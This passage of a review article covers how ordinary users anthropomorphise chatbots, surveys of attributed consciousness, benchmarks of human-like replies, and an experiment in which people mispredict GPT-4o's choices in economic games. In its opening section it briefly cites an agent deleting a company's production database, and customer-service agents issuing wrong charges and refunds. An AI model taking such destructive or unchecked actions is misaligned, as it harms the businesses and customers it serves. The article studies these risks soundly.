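# How ordinary users anthropomorphise language models, and what this does to the predictability of AI agents

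## What anthropomorphism and predictability mean

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as beliefs, feelings, intentions or ways of deciding, to something that is not human. People do it with animals, storms and gods. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving geometric shapes described them as chasing, fighting and escaping. People have anthropomorphised computer programs since the 1960s, and they do it daily with language models because the models answer in ordinary sentences.

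A language model is a program that has learned the statistical patterns in a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model set up to reply to what a person types or says. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can take actions such as sending email, editing files or buying things, as well as produce text.

A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until someone acts on it, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone sees it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents whose work a person reviews from agents that act without review. A programmer can catch faults in suggested code before using it, but when a customer-service agent works unattended, nobody checks its refunds before they are issued. Some actions are also hard to undo, as when one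 agent deleted a company's production database. According to the paper, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when working on its own. It therefore matters a great deal whether people can predict what an agent will do before they hand it a task.

### Feelings, manners and forecasts

Scholars disagree about whether "anthropomorphism" implies a mistake. *The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) defines it as "a mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for treating a system as human-like, whether or not its construction or behaviour warrants that. The neutral sense is better suited to studying predictions, because an expectation based on how people behave can be right. The title of *Humanlikeness as design,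 anthropomorphism as inference* makes another useful distinction, between the human-like features a designer may add, such as a name and a voice, and the inference the user makes.

In ordinary use, "anthropomorphism" covers at least three things. A user may say that a chatbot has feelings, and many users do think these systems are conscious to some degree. A user may type "please" and "thank you" out of habit, with no opinion about whether the chatbot has an inner life. Or a user may expect the system to behave as a person would, for example by keeping a promise, finding the same tasks easy, or asking before spending a large sum. This last expectation, which matters most with agents, is a prediction that the agent's next action will confirm or contradict.

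A user can expect a system to behave like a human while denying that it feels anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. In his example, which Freire and colleagues retell, a chess player does better to suppose that a program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace its circuits, and can do this without assuming anything about the program's real nature. The stance requires assuming only goals, information and a rational link between them, and Dennett would apply it to aliens too. Expecting human conduct also requires assuming human habits, weaknesses and priorities, so a user can be right that an agent pursues a goal but wrong about all of these additional assumptions.

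An experiment with 327 university students in German-speaking countries shows an expectation of this kind. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, played the students recorded exchanges with ChatGPT's voice function. In one, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will stay open, and ChatGPT tells her she has another thirty minutes. Some participants learned that she then got her lunch, others that she found the doors locked. Both versions end with Hannah telling the chatbot, in the same neutral tone, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." Although the chatbot has no information about the doors, participants expected it to detect sarcasm when they themselves knew of a reason for it, and to reply accordingly, for instance by apologising.

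About two thirds of these students reported extensive or very extensive experience with chatbots, so the error is not confined to novices. The study is a limited illustration, though, because Petrasch and Jucks did not ask whether the students thought the chatbot had feelings. The psychologist Boaz Keysar, whose experiments supplied the study's design, also found that people make the same mistake about human listeners. The students may have attributed their own knowledge to the chatbot, much as they would to a colleague, without holding any particular view of what a chatbot is.

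### ELIZA, polite computer users and the three-factor theory

The standard early example is ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum that held typed conversations using simple rules (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). It scanned each sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, matched the sentence against a template for that keyword, and combined the pieces with a stock phrase. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and returned "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a generic remark or brought back something from earlier in the conversation.

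Weizenbaum's main scripts for ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. He saw an advantage in this role because if a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, and so supplied the knowledge and reasoning themselves. Researchers now speak of the ELIZA effect when people read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. The effect matters for prediction because a tactful psychiatrist and a program that knows nothing about boats can give the same reply, but we should expect very different replies from them next.

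Language models make the impression of talking to somebody harder to dispel, whether or not it is an illusion. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, suggests that people infer a mind from fluent, responsive language, a rule of thumb that served them well for most of history, when only humans produced such language. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with language models. Freire and colleagues answer that a longer-lasting impression is not better evidence, and that improved performance could simply strengthen the ELIZA effect.

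Reeves and Nass's research programme, known as "computers are social actors", tested whether rules of conduct between people also hold between people and machines. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, Stanford students learned facts about American culture from a desktop computer, took a test, and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Students who rated the computer on that same machine gave it 5.6 on average, as if to spare its feelings, while those who rated it on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. Reeves and Nass did not think the students believed the computer had feelings. Anthropomorphism "is rare", they wrote, and people respond socially to media even while thinking it unreasonable. *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) likewise described people as mindlessly applying social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers.

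The original study had ten students in each condition, and its result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 people and found 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar favours the explanation that the effect occurs with new technology and wears off, in which case chatbots could still produce it for now. Heyselaar also suggests that people today may assume all computers share data, and so were polite in both rooms. Under either explanation, politeness toward a machine reveals little about what a person expects it to do.

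To explain when people anthropomorphise, most researchers use the three factors that the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo name in *On seeing human* (2007).

*Elicited agent knowledge* is what people already know about people, which comes readily to mind and which they apply to unfamiliar things. A chatbot that writes "I apologize for the confusion" brings that knowledge to mind. In *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI*, Karami, Lutz and colleagues (2026) sorted ChatGPT's replies into 17 such human-like behaviours. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* divides the knowledge into knowledge of oneself and knowledge of humans in general, which can lead to different predictions. A cautious user may expect an agent to be cautious because they would be, or bold because they think most people are.

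*Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and deal competently with one's surroundings. A user whose chatbot has just contradicted itself wants an explanation, and "it got confused" is an easy one to think of. *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported that unpredictability increases anthropomorphism. This suggests an awkward circle, in which users explain erratic behaviour in human terms and then use that explanation to predict what the chatbot will do next.

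*Sociality motivation* is the desire for company. Someone who lives alone and talks to a chatbot every evening has more reason to see it as a companion than someone who uses it to format spreadsheets. This factor probably matters less than the other two for tasks that people delegate to agents. The theory covers how readily people see a thing as human, but not how accurately they then predict its behaviour.

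### Predictability and its two sources

Predictability here means how closely a person's forecast of an agent's behaviour matches what the agent does. The same agent can therefore be predictable to the engineer who configured it and baffling to a customer. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) instead uses the word for the extent to which outcomes such as performance and safety can be anticipated, without reference to a particular user. Rabanser and colleagues use it for the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, so an agent could do well on their measure and still surprise its user.

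Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, draw on the theory of uncertainty to give two reasons why forecasts fail. The forecaster may have seen too little of the system (epistemic uncertainty), or the system may behave inconsistently (aleatory uncertainty). For example, a person can understand a die perfectly and still not know how it will land. Someone who has never seen a system at work has to rely on a general idea of such systems, and for chatbots that idea is often based on humans. A user whose idea is wrong can still be quite confident in it, and so may not feel uncertain.

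Suppose an agent that books flights always buys the cheapest ticket, even when this saves only four dollars and means a night in an airport. A user who imagines the agent as a human assistant expects it to book the direct flight, and is wrong on all ten of ten such trips. If the agent instead buys the cheapest ticket on seven trips and the direct flight on three, with no discernible pattern, even someone who knows these exact proportions can do no better than guess "cheapest" every time and be wrong on three trips.

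| Agent | Correct forecasts by someone who knows how it behaves | Correct forecasts by someone who expects a human assistant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always buys the cheapest ticket | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Buys the cheapest on 7 trips, the direct flight on 3 | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The user could probably correct their picture of the consistent agent by reading two or three itineraries. For the erratic agent, reading more itineraries won't raise anyone's score above seven unless they find a pattern in its behaviour. Otherwise, only changing the agent would help.

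Real agents vary from run to run, even on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task, with deliberate randomness turned off where possible. If *p* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times in five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. This score measures whether an agent's success repeats, rather than whether its actions do. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

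Many of the models also gave different results when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. This looks random to a user who regards "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request. Part of the apparent randomness may come from the user wrongly expecting the agent to treat the two alike, as a human assistant would, when the agent may consistently treat them differently.

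People seem poor at noticing randomness. Schuff and colleagues showed participants 20 restaurant reviews that a simple program had labelled positive or negative, then asked them to predict its labels for new sentences. Adding random noise to the program made their predictions worse, but they did not rate the program as less predictable. Showing them explanations of the labels changed their ratings but not their accuracy. The program only added up scores for individual words, and only 25 people saw each noisy version, so the result may not carry over to agents. Still, it shows that how well people think they can predict a system can differ from how well they actually predict it.

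### Trust, reliance and the steps between a cue and a decision

Trust is what people say or feel about a system, while reliance is what they do with its output or its offer to act, such as accepting advice or delegating a task. In the study with the restaurant reviews, participants who trusted the program more tended to predict it less accurately. Schuff and colleagues also cite work by Zana Buçinca and others in which people preferred and trusted one decision aid even though they performed worse with it than with another.

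Calibrated reliance means relying on a system where it performs well and not where it performs badly. If a system is good at some things and bad at others, a user who accepts everything and a user who rejects everything are both uncalibrated. In the simulated customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues ran, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. A calibrated manager might let such an agent answer routine questions but personally check the amounts charged or refunded. To do this, the manager needs to predict fairly accurately where the agent will fail.

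A system's human-like surface influences decisions of this kind through a causal chain of cues, attribution, prediction, delegation, and revision after an error. Suppose a travel agent program writes, "I'm sorry this is taking so long, I want to get it right." The apology is the cue. The user attributes conscientiousness to the program, predicts that it will ask before buying anything non-refundable, and so gives it a credit card and leaves it unsupervised. If the program then buys a non-refundable ticket without asking, the user has to revise some part of this reasoning.

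Any step in this chain can fail. A user may enjoy the apology without attributing human qualities to the program, or think it intelligent without expecting human caution from it. A user may even foresee the error and delegate anyway, because checking would take longer than the job is worth. So asking people whether chatbots have feelings is not enough to establish what they will delegate. Users can also revise their view of the program in different ways after an error. A user who concludes that it was careless still thinks of it as a kind of person, and may expect it to have learned from the mistake. A user who concludes that it buys whatever fits the literal request will probably include the word "refundable" next time.

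## Which mental states people attribute to chatbots, and what prompts them

Most of the evidence about which mental states people attribute to chatbots comes from questionnaires. Participants read a description of ChatGPT or talk to a chatbot for a few minutes, then rate how capable it is of feeling fear, remembering things, making plans or having conscious experiences. Some researchers also ask participants to describe the conversation in their own words, which shows what people notice without a list of mental states to rate. The ratings and descriptions differ a good deal, so it is hard to know what people believe.

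### Why ratings fall into two groups

A questionnaire may cover 20 or 40 capacities, and researchers want to know which of them go together. They usually use factor analysis, which looks for capacities whose ratings rise and fall together from one participant to the next. With two factors, the method treats the rating *r* that participant *i* gives to capacity *j* as a sum:

*r*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *a*ⱼ*E*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ*I*ᵢ + error

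Here *m*ⱼ is the average rating for that capacity, while *E*ᵢ and *I*ᵢ are the participant's positions on two underlying tendencies, called factors. The numbers *a*ⱼ and *b*ⱼ, called loadings, measure how strongly the capacity is linked to each factor. Researchers estimate the loadings from the correlations between ratings and name each factor after the capacities that have high loadings on it.

The factors come from correlations between ratings across participants, not from differences between the average ratings. People who give ChatGPT an unusually high rating for happiness tend to do the same for hope and relief, but their happiness rating predicts their memory rating much less well, so the mental states separate into groups. If every participant gave ChatGPT exactly 80 for memory and 10 for happiness, the averages would differ but there would be no correlations to analyse.

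In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states. They found two such groups with a related technique. The experience group included happiness, enjoyment and hope, and the intelligence group included memory, deciding and knowing. On a scale from 1 to 100, the intelligence items averaged 59 and the experience items averaged 12.

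People also distinguish thinking from feeling in other beings. Most of us think a baby can feel pain but cannot plan next week. ChatGPT looks like the reverse case, probably because its replies give plenty of evidence about thinking and very little about feeling. A week's menu that it writes, for example, suggests something like planning and recall, but doesn't show a feeling such as relief.

The number of groups depends partly on what the researchers ask about. Colombatto and her colleagues chose their 20 states to represent experience and intelligence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 capacities, including bodily ones such as feeling tired. These fell into three groups, which the researchers informally named cognitive, emotional and physiological. On a seven-point scale, participants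 rated language models 4.60 on average for cognitive capacities, 1.75 for emotional and 1.12 for physiological.

"Reasoning about things" and "remembering things" were grouped with the cognitive capacities, but "having intentions", "holding beliefs" and "having free will" were, surprisingly, grouped with the emotional ones. So a person can think a language model is very intelligent while doubting that it intends anything. A high rating for intelligence does not show that someone is taking Dennett's intentional stance towards the system.

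### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious

The best-known figure, 67%, comes from Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming's *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). They gave 300 US residents a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). The 67% are those who chose a number above 1. In a University of Waterloo announcement, Colombatto said that for most of the general public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science ran a similar headline, *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*.

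The 67% figure is the share of people who would not rule out that ChatGPT was conscious. It includes participants who chose 2 on the scale, meaning they thought consciousness extremely unlikely, so it does not show that 67% believed ChatGPT was conscious.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked their 410 participants the same question in July and August 2024, thirteen months after the original data collection, and 57% chose a number above 1. The median answer was 6, but the mean was 21.5 because a minority gave much higher ratings. The fall from 67% to 57% is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. But the later study also included a quiz with advice labelled as ChatGPT's, so it was not an exact repeat.

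*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. Asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, the public gave a median answer of 5% and the researchers 1%. The means were higher, at 16% and 12%, again because a minority in each group thought it quite likely. The two groups' answers were closer than talk of a gap between the public and experts would suggest.

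Data from 2025 show no steady rise in these attributions. Chen and her colleagues compared ratings from November 2024 with a new group's ratings from August 2025 on the ten capacities both groups had rated. The average for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22, while the average for emotional ones hardly changed (2.14 and 2.19). In Britain, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that most participants did not believe AI was truly conscious, even after a month of regular conversations with a chatbot. Neither study used Colombatto and Fleming's exact question, so the 67% cannot be updated from these results. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes public views as still "highly fluid" and warns that they may soon harden.

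Colombatto and Fleming also found that the more often people used ChatGPT, the more consciousness they attributed to it. Using it may lead people to see more of a mind in it, or people already inclined to see one may enjoy using it more. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate these explanations.

### A four-minute chat in ten countries

Reading a description of ChatGPT is a poor substitute for talking to it, and Americans may not be typical. The first study in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) addressed both problems by having 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes in their own language. It ran from August to October 2024, with 200 participants from the United States and 100 each from Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico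 and Brazil.

The conversations were about everyday subjects such as food. The researchers told participants they were talking to a chatbot, and instructed the chatbot not to claim a body, emotions or human identity. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot on ten five-point scales. The researchers counted the two points at the human end of each scale as anthropomorphism and the middle point as neutral.

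Almost 68% of participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely humanlike, and 25% rated it as similarly machine-like. Larger shares called it intelligent (90%), empathetic (78%) and conscious (75%). On all ten scales, which also covered feelings, morality and having a soul, the human side was a more common choice than either the middle or the opposite side.

On the humanlike scale, ratings averaged 3.98 out of 5 among participants in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 among those in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers grouped the countries this way after seeing the data, and part of the gap may come from differences between countries in how readily people choose high ratings on any scale. Ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally more distant from the United States (*r* = 0.52), but with only ten countries this correlation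 was not statistically significant.

Ratings rose with age up to a point and then declined. They did not differ significantly between men and women, or between heavy and light users of AI. Colombatto and Fleming did find a difference between heavy and light users, but they asked about consciousness after a written description, while this study asked about being humanlike after a conversation.

The researchers also asked participants open questions about what had made them feel they were talking to a human, and what had made them feel they were not. Three of the researchers drew up a list of themes from a sample of the answers and added ten from the academic literature, such as consciousness and morality. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then labelled the answers of all 1,100 participants.

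| Aspect | Share who rated the chatbot this way | Share who mentioned it in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation flow | Not among the scales | 32.1% |
| Understanding the user's perspective | Not among the scales | 24.4% |
| Response speed | Not among the scales | 22.5% |
| Authenticity | Not among the scales | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 90% | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 78% | 5.5% |
| Consciousness | 75% | Under 0.5% |

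The labels cover both favourable and unfavourable comments, so the 22.5% for response speed includes people who thought the chatbot replied too fast or too slowly to be human.

The labelling was also unreliable. When two researchers independently labelled the answers of 100 participants, their agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Gemini scored 0.53 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. Errors of this size could change the order of the most common themes, but they are unlikely to explain why consciousness is almost absent. Even if Gemini had missed four out of five mentions, fewer than 2.5% of participants would have brought it up.

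### What people mean when they rate a chatbot as conscious

Suppose a woman in Brazil discusses recipes with the chatbot for four minutes and then rates it as somewhat conscious. She may believe that it has an inner life. She may never have thought about it, and may have chosen a generous answer because the questionnaire required an answer. Or she may mean only that the chatbot kept track of what she said, as when we say that a driver is conscious of the cyclist ahead.

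Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire itself prompts many of these answers, since people rarely mention consciousness unprompted. This is plausible, but the open answers are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The researchers asked what had made the conversation feel human, and people usually answer such questions by describing what they observed. For example, someone explaining why they thought a colleague was angry will mention that the colleague slammed a door. A participant who was convinced that the chatbot was conscious might still have written that the conversation flowed well.

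The figures for intelligence support this objection. Nine in ten participants rated the chatbot as intelligent, but fewer than one in ten mentioned intelligence. Nobody would conclude from this that the others didn't mean their ratings. The study's design also made consciousness an unlikely topic, because the chatbot talked about food and was instructed not to claim feelings.

Comparing different scales gives better evidence that the form of the question matters. In the same summer, three quarters of Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants chose the conscious side of a five-point scale, while the median rating among Americans in Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's study was 6 out of 100. The wording probably accounts for part of this difference. Participants in the second study rated whether ChatGPT clearly had conscious experiences, which is harder to read as meaning "attentive". But most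 participants in the first study lived outside the United States, and all of them had just talked to the chatbot, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of wording.

In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's data, people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious also credited it with more fear, pleasure and hope. Their consciousness ratings were much more weakly linked to their ratings for memory and planning. One would expect this if many participants understood the question about consciousness as being about feeling.

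A chatbot can seem conscious to people who don't believe it is. The clearest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues, who asked people separately how conscious AI assistants seem during interactions and whether they think AI assistants are "actually conscious". The two answers correlated only weakly (0.28 to 0.30). Belief that the assistants are conscious correlated fairly strongly with belief that they have emotions, know of their own existence, and feel pleased or hurt (0.56 to 0.72). Kirk and colleagues also cite global surveys in which about a third of people had at some point felt that an AI seemed conscious.

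Their experiment shows that the impression also changes more easily than the belief. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". At one extreme it joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed personal interest in the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. Around 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

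People who used the warmer versions rated how conscious AI seems 11 points higher, out of 100, than people who used the colder ones, and rated whether it really is conscious 5 points higher. In a separate group who had only one session, the warmer versions made no detectable difference to this belief a month later. The change in belief after four weeks is modest, but it shows that people sometimes mean it literally when they say chatbots have minds.

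Some attributions of mental states to chatbots are clearly figurative. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, a systematic review found that users regularly ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems they acknowledge do not have them, much as people say that a car doesn't want to start. A high rating for consciousness on a single scale is therefore decent evidence that a chatbot seemed lifelike to someone, but weak evidence that they have a settled belief that it is conscious. It is even weaker evidence of what they expect an agent to do.

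### Machine, tool or companion

People also hear about language models from advertisements, news reports and teachers, which may influence the mental states they attribute to chatbots. Chen and colleagues tested this in November 2024 with 470 US adults who had no specialist knowledge of AI. They randomly assigned participants to watch one of three videos, or none, before rating the 40 capacities.

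The videos drew on Dennett's account of how we explain behaviour. Besides the intentional stance, Dennett described a physical stance, which explains a thing by its mechanism, and a design stance, which explains it by its purpose. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and explained which tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. All three lasted less than five minutes and shared the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how models learn from data.

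Only the companion video changed the ratings of mental capacities. Participants who watched it rated cognitive capacities at 5.00 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups combined, and emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 1.62. Their ratings for emotions were still low, and ratings for physiological capacities stayed at the bottom of the scale in every group, so the video did not lead people to think of language models as human in every respect.

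The difference remained when Chen and colleagues removed the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned. Viewers had apparently drawn their own conclusions about the other capacities, rather than only repeating what the video had told them. This check cannot rule out that they guessed what the researchers were hoping to find.

Explaining how language models work did not make people attribute less of a mind to them. The group that watched the machine video gave much the same ratings as the group that watched nothing, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines. Watching any video made participants more confident in their ratings, whatever those ratings were. This is a little worrying, because a short explanation meant to correct a misunderstanding may instead make people surer of it.

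In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, and the companion video again raised the ratings. This time participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of prepared answers from a fictitious system, Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. In every group, participants' final choice agreed with Theta's between 74% and 77% of the time.

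When Theta contradicted itself, participants as a whole went along with 62% of its answers, but those who had watched the machine video went along with only 57%. When its answers were consistent, the machine group followed them as readily as the other participants did. The machine video may have made people read more critically, even though it had not changed their ratings of what language models can do. However, the questions were trivia with nothing at stake, and people might respond differently if they were deciding whether to let an agent spend their money.

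Working with Theta also lowered the ratings. In the companion group, the average rating for cognitive capacities was 5.83 among participants who rated language models before answering the questions and 5.41 among those who rated them afterwards. In the tool group, the averages were 5.33 and 4.79. This analysis was exploratory, and Theta was a harsh introduction to language models because it contradicted itself half the time. Still, the analysis suggests that a few minutes of disappointing experience can undo much of the effect of a flattering video.

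### Human-like behaviour in the models' replies

A chatbot's replies provide cues throughout a conversation. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) examined which features of conversations generated by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus make the model seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* summarises a survey of this kind, in which replies seemed more conscious when the model reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotion, while displays of knowledge mattered less. People also reacted in opposite ways to the same cue, so an expression of sadness may move one reader but seem fake to another.

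These cues differ from the conversation flow and response speed that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' participants mentioned, but the two results are compatible because the cues here concern what makes text seem conscious, while those participants described what makes a chat feel human. GPT-4o was also instructed not to profess emotions in the ten-country study, so its users had little chance to react to such statements.

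*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnthroBench, a test of how often models produce such cues. It covers 14 behaviours in four categories: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of internal states such as emotions, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. The behaviours include using "I" and validating the user's feelings.

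AnthroBench tests models in whole conversations, with a second language model playing the user, whereas many earlier tests score a model's reply to a single question. It uses 120 opening questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?", each adapted to eight scenarios. There are two scenarios each for friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning, such as organising a trip. This gives 960 conversations per model, each with five exchanges, for a total of 4,800 replies.

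Three further language models labelled the replies. Each model checked a reply three times for a given behaviour, and the researchers used its most frequent label. They counted the behaviour as present if at least two of the three models detected it. For "I" and similar pronouns, they used a simple word count. The models' labels agreed with those of human raters about as well as the human raters' labels agreed with one another.

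Ibrahim and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, all models from 2024. The four showed similar patterns of human-like behaviour. First-person pronouns and validation were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's replies. Human-like behaviour was most common in the friendship and life-coaching scenarios. The frequencies are probably higher than in ordinary use because the opening questions were designed to invite such behaviour.

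A test with single questions would have missed much of this. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour first showed it in the second exchange or later. When a reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply was also more likely to contain another. A user who asks one quick question may therefore see fewer of these behaviours than a user who has a longer conversation.

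A model's instructions can also change how human it seems. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the four models under test, also played the simulated user, with instructions to behave like a person. When people rated a sample of the conversations for human-likeness on a five-point scale, the simulated user averaged 4.46 and the chatbots 3.47.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether these human-like behaviours influence real users. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. On a five-point questionnaire, people rated the first version at 4.0 and the second at 3.25.

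The participants also wrote a short description of the chatbot, and a program estimated whether a human pronoun such as "she" or a non-human one such as "it" would fit better in place of the chatbot's name. For the typical participant, a human pronoun was four times as likely to fit as a non-human one after talking to the more human-like version, and three times as likely after talking to the less human-like one. This measure avoids prompting people with words like "conscious", but they may still write about a chatbot as they would about a person without meaning it literally.

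The experiment changed many behaviours at once, so it does not show which ones led people to see the chatbot as human. Removing "I" from every reply, for example, might change that impression a lot or hardly at all. The four models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and found that the average score rose by almost one point a year.

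## How people predict what an agent will choose for them

Researchers can study what people expect of an agent by asking them to forecast its choices, paying them for good forecasts, and comparing the forecasts with what the model does. Choices without a correct answer are especially useful here because users need to know more than whether the agent can do the task, which is all they need to know for arithmetic. A user who delegates a donation, for example, needs to know how generous the agent will be.

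### Nine choices and a paid forecast

He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) report the fullest experiment of this kind in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. In January 2025 they recruited 300 people living in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Participants first made nine choices for themselves, using tokens worth a tenth of a cent each. They then learned that an AI chatbot had answered the same questions on behalf of a human user. After reading the instructions the chatbot had received, they predicted its average answer. A prediction within 10% of that average earned 100 tokens, or ten cents.

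The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Its instructions described it as "a powerful decision-making agent" and the user as busy.

Two of the choices concerned risk. In the first, participants could wager any part of 100 tokens, with a 35% chance of getting back three times the wager and otherwise losing it. In the second, they could wager any part of 200 tokens, with an even chance of getting back two and a half times the wager. In a question about delay, participants had to state how many tokens in 60 days would be as good as 150 tokens in 30 days.

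Participants divided tokens between themselves and a stranger in four sharing games, which economists call dictator games because the recipient has no say. In one game the stranger received two tokens for each token given, and in another only half a token.

The last two choices involved strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each chose to cooperate or defect. Both earned 80 tokens if both cooperated and 70 if both defected, but a player earned ten more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other did. In a "beauty contest", everyone picked a whole number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two thirds of the average won 5,000 tokens.

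| Problem | People chose | People predicted for the AI | GPT-4o chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager from 100 tokens, 35% chance | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 |
| Wager from 200 tokens, 50% chance | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 |
| Tokens in 60 days equal to 150 in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 |
| Gift from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 |
| Gift from 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 |
| Gift from 100 tokens, doubled for the stranger | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 |
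| Gift from 100 tokens, halved for the stranger | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, % cooperating | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 |
| Beauty contest | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 |

How GPT-4o differed from people varied with the task and the odds. It wagered less than people did when the odds were poor and more when the odds were good. It gave away about half of its tokens in the plain sharing games, where people gave just over a quarter, yet it cooperated in only 10% of prisoner's dilemmas. Someone who concluded from the sharing games that GPT-4o was kind would have badly mispredicted its choices in the dilemma. In every row, the predictions stayed close to what people themselves had chosen.

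### How much of the difference people foresaw

He and colleagues describe these predictions with a simple model. Let *m* be the average human choice in a problem and *b* the amount by which the AI departs from it, so that the AI chooses *m* + *b*. A person whose own choice is *a* then expects the AI to choose

ρ*a* + (1 − ρ)*m* + *rb*

Anthropomorphic projection means predicting that an AI's choice will be closer to the average human choice than it is. The number *r*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the difference between the two choices that people foresee. At *r* = 1 they foresee all of it, and at *r* = 0 they expect the AI to choose exactly as the average person does, so a lower *r* means stronger projection. The number ρ (rho), also between 0 and 1, measures self-projection, where people predict that an AI will choose as they would themselves.

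Across the whole group, people's own choices average out to *m*, so ρ drops out and the average prediction is *m* + *rb*. This allows the researchers to estimate *r* for each problem from three averages:

accuracy = 1 − |*P* − *Y*| / (|*P* − *Y*| + |*P* − *X*|)

Here *P* is the average prediction, *Y* the AI's average choice and *X* the average human choice. The result is 1 if the prediction matches the AI, 0 if it matches the humans, and 0.5 if it lies halfway between them.

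In the plain 100-token sharing game, people gave 27.27 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o would give 31.68, but it gave 48.94. GPT-4o therefore gave 21.67 tokens more than people did, and the prediction was 17.26 too low. Accuracy is 1 − 17.26/21.67 = 0.20, which means people predicted about a fifth of the difference between the human and AI choices.

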